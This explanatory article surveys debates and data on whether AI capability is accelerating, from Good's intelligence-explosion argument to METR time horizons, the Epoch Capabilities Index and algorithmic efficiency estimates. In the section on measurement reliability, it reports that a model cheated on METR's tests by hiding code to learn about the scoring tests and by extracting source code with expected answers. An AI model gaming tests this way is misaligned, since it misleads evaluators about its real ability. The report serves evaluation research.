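# Is machine intelligence growing ever faster, and can intelligence be separated from the human body?

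## What do people claim about the growth of machine intelligence and the human body?

Debate about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often mixes two disputes. The first is whether machines improve at a steady rate, or at a rate that keeps rising because better machines help to build better machines. The second is what intelligence is, and whether it can exist and grow apart from human bodies and societies. Accelerationists hold that each unit of computation, energy or money yields more and more machine intelligence, that each gain helps to produce the next, and that people may eventually join their minds to a greater machine mind. Some critics doubt the claims about pace, while others deny that intelligence could be moved from a body into a machine.

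### Good's argument and the forecasts that followed

The founding argument came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

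The argument tacitly assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) makes this assumption explicit, calls it the proportionality thesis, and points out how it might fail. Suppose a 10% improvement allows only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would still be more intelligent than its designer, but intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

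The word "singularity" has a separate history. In mathematics it means a point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, first used the term in a 1983 opinion article. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used it more narrowly, for the creation of minds greater than human ones. He reasoned mainly from the steady improvement of computer hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Today people use "singularity" loosely for any bewildering technological change, strictly for growth that reaches infinity, and most often for Good's loop of machines improving machines.

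The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, so the falling price of computing could be used to predict when humanlike machines would arrive. His later *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) explains the calculation. Computer vision programs need about a billion operations a second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by volume gives about 100 trillion operations a second, and Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach that figure by about 2030. His first estimate, in the early 1970s, had been a hundred times lower, which suggests that such estimates are very uncertain.

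In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) widened the argument to all technology and to biological evolution. He argued that each stage supplies the tools for the next, and that when one method of computing reaches its limits, another replaces it. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter highly critical of Kurzweil, he predicts that a machine will be able to do everything any human can do by 2029, and that merging with machines will increase human intelligence a billionfold by 2045.

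### Growth, exponential growth and acceleration

Forecasts like these mix claims that sound alike but need different evidence. Growing capability means only that newer machines do more than older ones. Exponential growth means that capability multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Acceleration, in the strict sense, is the further claim that the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In everyday speech, people blur the last two because an exponential curve also gets steeper (the step from 16 to 32 is larger than the step from 1 to 2), although the percentage growth never changes.

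The table shows when a quantity that starts at 1 reaches each level, first if it doubles at a fixed interval and then if each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| | Reaches 2 | Reaches 4 | Reaches 8 | Reaches 16 | Reaches 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes two years | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
| Each doubling takes half as long as the last | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 3.75 | Year 3.875 |

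The intervals in the bottom row (2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on) approach a total of four years. The row grows hyperbolically, following the formula 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed, and reaches infinity at year 4. Chalmers takes the example of halving intervals from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined machines designing their own processors. Each new processor makes the designers faster, so the next one arrives in half the calendar time.

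Nothing physical reaches infinity, and hyperbolic trends have misled people before. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, researchers at the University of Illinois noticed in 1960 that two thousand years of human population growth fitted a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. The researchers meant this as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.2% a year in 1963 and fell to 0.9% by 2023. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human level to far beyond it, says that frictions usually bend such curves into an S shape long before they would reach infinity.

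Growth can also accelerate without becoming infinite by any particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes one such case, in which each generation of machines improves on the last by a growing proportion, but building a generation always takes some minimum time. The same paper warns that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. The table gives a simple example of the difficulty, since its two rows would look identical to an observer who checked only at the start and at year 2.

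A logarithmic chart makes acceleration easier to see. Equal steps on its vertical axis represent equal multiplications, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year rises the same distance each year, so it forms a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate. The line bends upward only if the growth rate increases, however large the numbers become.

Kurzweil reported such a bend in a plot of the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The annual growth rate therefore rose from about 26% to 41% to 100%, which is acceleration in the strict sense. But his plot tracks the price of computation and doesn't show whether intelligence follows the same curve.

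Some researchers dispute even the exponential claim. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR reports that time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the METR data available early that year and found that growth had already passed its steepest point. They presented this result as a warning that forecasts are fragile, and made no firm forecast of their own.

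### Intelligence has no natural unit

Intelligence has no standard unit like joules for energy or dollars for money. Nor can it be counted like compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay older than today's language models, the writer Kevin Kelly asks how anyone would rank the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus. A squirrel remembers the locations of thousands of acorns, which no person can do, but it does most other things worse than people. Kelly considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Many psychologists disagree, at least about people, and hold that a general factor underlies performance across different mental tests. Even if they are right, that factor may not apply to machines.

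Without a unit of intelligence, the choice of scale can create or remove an acceleration. Suppose five successive models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a test, which is linear progress. Raising 2 to the power of each score gives 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which is exponential growth. Doing the same to those numbers gives 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion, with doubling times that shrink at every step. The models and their ranking haven't changed. Taking logarithms reverses the process, which is why Chalmers concedes that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one.

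*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a trend in which the length of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every seven months, and concludes that the systems become more than three times as capable each year. The arithmetic is right if capability means task length. But a model that handles tasks three times as long need not be three times as intelligent, and on a scale that counted doublings, the same trend would be linear. Kurzweil himself has described progress as linear. He told Kelly that each added level in a machine's hierarchy of abilities requires exponentially more computation and complexity, so the number of levels grows at a linear pace.

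If a model succeeded at least half the time on tasks of every length, its 50% time horizon would be infinite, even though its other abilities would remain finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that time horizons are therefore probably unsuitable for detecting an intelligence explosion. Tests scored as a percentage have the opposite problem. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so progress seems to stall as models approach the top.

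*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes intelligence from speed, which is easier to measure and therefore a tempting substitute. Vinge had already explained why the two differ. He doubted that running a dog's mind at enormous speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

Claims about growth can still be meaningful despite these difficulties. Chalmers drops the notion of general intelligence and requires only a specific ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and another ability that people care about and that rises with it. Both are testable. However, each claim of explosive growth then covers only the abilities that someone has linked to the self-reinforcing one, so an explosion in programming would not by itself show one in judgement or practical skill.

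### Bodies, substrates and merger

Embodiment means that thinking depends on a body that senses, acts and has needs. Modest theories hold that minds like ours develop only through a body, while stronger ones hold that bodily activity is part of thinking itself. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes the zoologist Matthew Cobb, who observes that brains interact with the body and the surrounding world from the moment they begin to develop.

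Substrate independence is the claim that a mind is a pattern of processing that could run on any suitable material. Vinge reports that AI researchers at a 1992 workshop generally agreed with it, but the workshop was called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks" and so was unlikely to attract many doubters. Chalmers argues that the brain, like every other organ, appears to be a system of parts that obey laws, which people could in principle reproduce. Kelly replies that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory. In practice, he argues, the material determines what a mind can do quickly enough to matter, so a mind in dry silicon would think differently from one in wet tissue.

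Embodiment and substrate independence are compatible, because a mind might need a body but not a biological one. A robot body, or perhaps a simulated one, could then be enough.

Merger means joining human minds with machine intelligence. The mildest route is a brain implant. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two routes that go further: gradually replacing the brain's parts, or scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. Chalmers thinks people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines.

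Both disputes depend on what compute measures. If intelligence is computation, its price falls as computing gets cheaper, engineers can move it from one material to another, and many machines can pool it. Moravec's calculation makes sense on that view, and so does copying a mind. If intelligence depends on bodies that explore the world and on societies that store and correct knowledge, compute measures only part of what intelligence requires. Doubling the number of processors does not double the experience of handling objects, the supply of laboratory results or the quality of institutions. The pace of growth would then depend largely on collective intelligence, the problem-solving ability of a whole group.

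Even if intelligence does need a body, that would not settle whether machine intelligence will grow ever faster. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, reply that their case does not require machines to be conscious or easy to disembody. A machine could reshape the world without having a mind like ours. The need for bodies and physical experiments would weaken the case for an explosion only if it slowed the cycle of self-improvement. Embodiment is a more direct problem for merger, because someone who hopes to live on as a computer program needs the program to preserve whatever the body contributed.

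### The main positions

Opinions on growth and opinions on bodies combine in many ways.

- Kurzweil expects acceleration and merger together, with most of civilisation's intelligence eventually nonbiological.
- Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defends the possibility of fast growth without merger, in which machines reinvest their intelligence in better machines and leave human abilities far behind.
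- Vinge thought that closer links between people and computers might reach superhuman intelligence more easily than AI alone.
- The economist Robin Hanson, on Yudkowsky's reading, expects machines to speed up the whole economy gradually, without any one system running away from the rest.
- Sceptics about the trend, among them Ge and colleagues, think growth curves will flatten or have already begun to.
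- Kelly expects a profusion of machine minds, each beyond people in some respects, with no single scale on which they all rise.
- Some defenders of embodiment accept that machines could think as people do but expect this to require robots that learn by acting in the world.
- People who locate intelligence in societies see machines as new contributors to collective intelligence, whose effect depends on the institutions around them.
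- Chalmers accepts substrate independence and takes the explosion seriously, yet he distrusts forecasts drawn from hardware trends and wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

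## Are machine capabilities growing faster than before?

Two widely cited measures of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, have risen faster since 2024 than before. Researchers disagree about whether growth is still speeding up or sped up once and then held steady. They also disagree about how well either measure reflects ordinary work.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

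A benchmark, meaning a standard test for AI models, usually covers only a short stretch of progress. Early models score almost nothing on it, and a few years later the best models answer nearly everything correctly. The research organisation Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to join many of these short scales into a long one. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

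The approach comes from educational testing, where statisticians need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that Epoch scaled to match the ECI, and the ECI rests on the same idea. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

*p* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

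Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, a model succeeds 88% of the time when its ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% of the time when it is two units below. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the recorded answers. Models that took several tests link those tests, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same one.

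The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for all other scores. A score of 160 therefore doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 80. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. Linear growth on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

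### How METR calculates a time horizon

Ge and colleagues set out the five steps that METR followed in its original 2025 study.

1. METR assembles tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 included 66 small pieces of software work, longer problems in programming and cybersecurity, and open-ended research engineering tasks that take an expert about eight hours.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records or estimates how long each one takes them.
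3. AI models attempt the same tasks, and METR scores each attempt automatically.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why the first two steps matter. No single test has both questions easy enough for GPT-2, the 2019 model that opens the series, and questions hard enough for recent models. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts very different tests on one scale.

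The curve in step four has nearly the same form as Epoch's:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Setting *p* to 80% and using natural logarithms gives a task length of *h* × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The gap can be much wider. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours for 50% success and only one hour for 80%, which implies a β of about 0.5. A model like that solves some very long tasks while still failing a fifth of the one-hour ones.

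A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, so it doesn't mean the model works for 12 hours or can replace someone for one and a half workdays.

The table gives values from both series. The time horizons come from Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), except those for the two models that follow Claude Opus 4.6, which come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The latest ECI scores come from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

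| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No reliable value | 162 |
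| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | – | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 166 |

METR's original study found that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. The doubling time was about six months between GPT-4 and o1, and less than four months between o1 and GPT-5. After METR updated its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated from the new figures that the horizon was doubling every 3.5 months for recent models, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

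### Epoch's test for acceleration

A few steep recent points don't prove that a trend has changed, and a flexible curve can fit past data better than a straight line just by matching the noise. So in April 2026, Epoch tested how well different curves predicted results that came after the data they were fitted to.

Epoch applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, *y* is the score and *t* is time.

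| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | *a* + *bt* | A constant rate of progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a change of slope, or both |
| Line with a possible break | A statistical rule chooses between one slope and two | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | A rate that rises ever more slowly |
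| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | A rate that rises by equal steps |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | A rate that rises at a pace set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | A rate that rises by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | An infinite score at date *t*₀ |

Developers train reasoning models to work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the first reasoning model in METR's series. Epoch took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting, so even the single straight line represents exponential growth in task length. The exponential curve represents much faster growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

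Epoch tested the curves with an expanding window. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted every curve and compared again, until the data ran out. The main measure of success, which Epoch chose in advance, was the average size of the errors over the following six months.

Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the companies' main numbered releases. To test how stable each top-ranked curve's position was, it removed single observations or blocks of 10% of the data and checked whether another curve then ranked first. Epoch calls this an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

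Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onward. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted scores best. Reasoning models started above the level the older trend predicted, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

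A single straight line described the WeirdML V2 results best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not recently focused their training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

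The result is good evidence that progress on these tests sped up, but weaker evidence about the cause. Over the same few months, companies trained models to reason, gave them more compute to answer questions, and used more reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Epoch's test cannot separate the effects of these changes. The split between reasoning models and other models also benefits from hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 would have known where to divide them.

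### One jump or continuing acceleration?

Epoch's best-performing curve combines a jump with a steeper straight line, so the growth rate rose once. An intelligence explosion would require it to keep rising.

Shortly after a change, the possibilities can be impossible to tell apart. The table shows three imaginary scores that all gain 10 points a year until year 2 and then 20 points in year 3.

| | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
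|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump, then the old rate | 120 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| New, faster, steady rate | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Rate that keeps rising | 120 | 140 | 170 | 210 |

An observer in year 3 sees the same number in every row. Even a faster rate that lasts two years may turn out to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts this, arguing that companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it took only a small share of their compute, but can't multiply it as easily once it takes a large share. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave time horizons about ten times longer than two years at the old rate, and that gain would remain after growth slowed.

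The apparent trend also depends on the success rate chosen. Commenters on the same post pointed out that METR's 80% series looks like a burst of rapid improvement followed by a return to the older slope, while the 50% series shows no clear slowdown. Todd likewise found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above trend at 50% and on or slightly below it at 80%.

Claude Mythos Preview then seemed to many people like the start of a new acceleration. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd offered several explanations, including chance, an unusually large training run, and AI systems making Anthropic's researchers more productive. He thought the first two were the most plausible, and proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases also beat the trend on the ECI.

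The later scores give little evidence of a further acceleration among public models. The ECI rose by about 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. This is a crude comparison of three models, and the earlier period includes the jump that came with reasoning, so the underlying rate may still have risen slightly. But if it had risen sharply, the second figure should have been higher than the first.

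METR's study of Anthropic estimated that the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that data from the unreleased models rule this out. A pseudonymous forum user, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the points also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which would mean that growth accelerated, but by less than the 1.9 figure suggests.

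### Two technologies that level off

Ge and colleagues also think that reasoning changed the trend, but they draw a different conclusion. They treat the base language model and its reasoning ability as two technologies, each improving along an S-curve, quickly at first and then more slowly until it levels off. By their account, the cost of making base models larger was already causing their improvement to level off when reasoning arrived and kept overall growth going.

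Their model multiplies the two:

*h* = γ₁ × *B* × (1 + γ₂ × *R*).

*B* is the quality of the base model and *R* is the quality of its reasoning, which is set to zero for models that don't reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. The multiplication reflects the idea that reasoning is useless without a good base model but greatly improves a good one.

A simplified version of the model helps explain why growth could look exponential for years and then stop. In this version, total capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, with turning points spaced evenly in time. At first all of them grow exponentially, and their growth rates add up. As each technology levels off, it stops contributing to growth. Total capability keeps rising until the last one flattens, but its growth rate falls throughout. The simplified version therefore cannot produce the acceleration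 that Epoch found. The fitted model can, because reasoning contributes nothing at first and then adds to growth for a while.

When the model is fitted to METR's data up to November 2025, the turning point for base models falls in November 2024 and the one for reasoning falls in June 2026. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential line until about July 2026 and then flatten. If the time horizon instead kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours in spring 2026 to 128 hours by spring 2027.

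Ge and colleagues report a smaller average error for their model than for METR's exponential, but they warn that the comparison isn't rigorous. Their model has more adjustable parameters, and they tested it on the same data they used to fit it. The comparison also uses errors in the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the few longest horizons, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

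Data from 2026 are strong evidence against the single S-curve that the same paper fitted as a simpler alternative. That curve is steepest in June 2025, and an S-curve of this type always reaches half its final height at its steepest point. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about three hours, so the curve's ceiling could hardly be much above six hours. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are at least double that, although the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 extends down to five hours.

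The two-technology model is harder to test because it predicted a slowdown only from mid-2026. The evidence since then shows no plateau. The top ECI score rose from 162 to 166 between June and September. In November, METR published a new set of evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still on an exponential path.

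A few months is a short test, though. The hypothesis also has an exception for new breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning, so its defenders could attribute continued growth to a third technology. To make the hypothesis testable, they would need to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

### Why the measurements are becoming less reliable

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails enough of the harder tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat, and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger set "nearly saturated". The Decoder reports that only five of the set's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

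This is why METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The central estimate is 12 hours, up from three hours for GPT-5 six months earlier, which means a doubling every three months. The bottom of the range would mean a doubling every eight months, slower than the original trend, and the top would mean one every six weeks. Timothy Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy", and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or might be a statistical artefact.

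A separate problem is that models can cheat on tests. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score its work, and in another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

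The estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated, and METR considers none of these values reliable. At one doubling every four months, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Each way of counting can be defended, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

Saturation also affects mixed indexes like the ECI, though less visibly, because the leading models' scores depend on whichever hard tests remain. Todd's best guess is that mathematics drives the top of Epoch's index, while programming and longer practical tasks have more weight in Anthropic's. Jaeho Lee's breakdown shows that the choice of tests can change which model leads. GPT-6 Astra leads overall and scores 170 on mathematics alone, but it scores 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's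 167.

Researchers respond by writing harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering fields from chip design to law, on which the best model scored 12%. A new test leaves room for improvement, but it has no past scores, so it cannot show whether progress is faster than it was in 2023.

The most serious limitation is that benchmarks favour work whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning also works best on this kind of work, so Epoch warns that the acceleration it found may be less general than it appears. Nathan Witkin makes a stronger version of this criticism in *Against the METR graph*, drawing partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom include penalties for mistakes.

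Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If this made all the recorded times twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the growth rate would be the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because long tasks are expensive to time and fewer people attempt them.

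METR's November evaluations include less clearly defined tasks. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations that METR staff judged to be of no use, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that the models' judgement lags behind their programming ability, but not how fast that judgement is improving. Measuring that would require repeating the same tasks with several generations of models.

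### Do the trends hold in real work?

In November 2026, Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with evidence from inside AI companies. He calculates that at 80% success, AI systems handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer, at roughly nine and six hours respectively. He adds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

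Whether progress is accelerating depends more on how fast real-work and benchmark horizons grow than on how far apart they are. If real tasks were always 33 times harder than benchmark tasks, real-work horizons would be about five doublings behind but would grow just as fast. If real-work horizons grow more slowly, the benchmark trend overstates the speed of progress as well as its current level.

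OpenAI's own publications support part of this argument. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of infrastructure code.

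These percentages can be converted into approximate time horizons with METR's formula, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimate is much less secure because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. Still, it suggests that agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones, which could explain how Naam finds slow growth at 80% while OpenAI reports rapid improvement on longer tasks.

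Part of the gap in length probably comes from how each side estimates the time humans need. METR's times are for skilled programmers who may be new to a problem, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. A full tenfold correction would reduce his gaps to about threefold and fourfold. His benchmark figures are also projections from the ECI, in a range where METR has few tasks to check them against. An error of five ECI points would double or halve the estimate.

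Measures of real work also have selection problems. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also gave agents more complex work as the year went on. If the tasks within each length group became harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. The rates could also overstate the improvement, because researchers may avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produce. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks, with people who know the work scoring the results, would remove much of this uncertainty.

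## How fast is intelligence per unit of compute, energy and money rising?

A model can score higher than its predecessor because its developer spent more on it. To measure efficiency, researchers therefore fix a level of performance and track how much compute, energy or money it takes to reach it over time. All three amounts are falling quickly. By most published estimates, the training compute required falls by a factor of 2 to 20 each year. The accuracy small models deliver per watt has slightly more than doubled each year, and better algorithms alone cut the price of a given test score by about two-thirds a year. It is much harder to tell whether any of these improvements is speeding up.

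### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The simplest method is to pick one famous result and track how much compute is needed to match it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites such a calculation for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with 44 times less training compute, so the requirement halved about every 15 months.

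*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance fell. It measures performance by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, much faster than chips improved, though growth in compute contributed even more to the models' overall performance.

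This estimate rests on the doubtful assumption that all developers had equally good software at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, acknowledges that the statistical model was built on this assumption. Developers with better methods and data often have more compute as well, so the model can fail to separate the two advantages. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

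Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced perplexity with a general capability score, the one that Epoch rescales to make the ECI. They fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, then related it to training compute with the equation

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the software. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. Across three such families, *k* averaged 0.168, so doubling the compute added about 0.12 points of capability. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 points a year. A developer would have needed about two and a half doublings of compute to gain as much without better software, which makes the efficiency gain about sixfold a year and the halving time about four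 and a half months.

The estimates are very uncertain because they depend heavily on *k*. Two of Meta's model families imply gains of fourfold and fivefold, while the third implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why the third family differed.

Simpler comparisons can be badly wrong over short periods. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that roughly fivefold gain were repeated every month, the improvement would be more than 200 million times a year. A comparison over a longer period is more believable. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scored far higher on a broad knowledge test, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold a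 year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike most published estimates, this guess is meant to include post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

### How much of the gain comes from new ideas?

DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, has a broadly similar design to GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would make it about a million times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of such large gains by retraining old designs and adding or removing individual improvements.

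At small scale, most of the improvements tested saved less than a factor of two in compute. All the improvements together saved a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings, because some of them overlapped.

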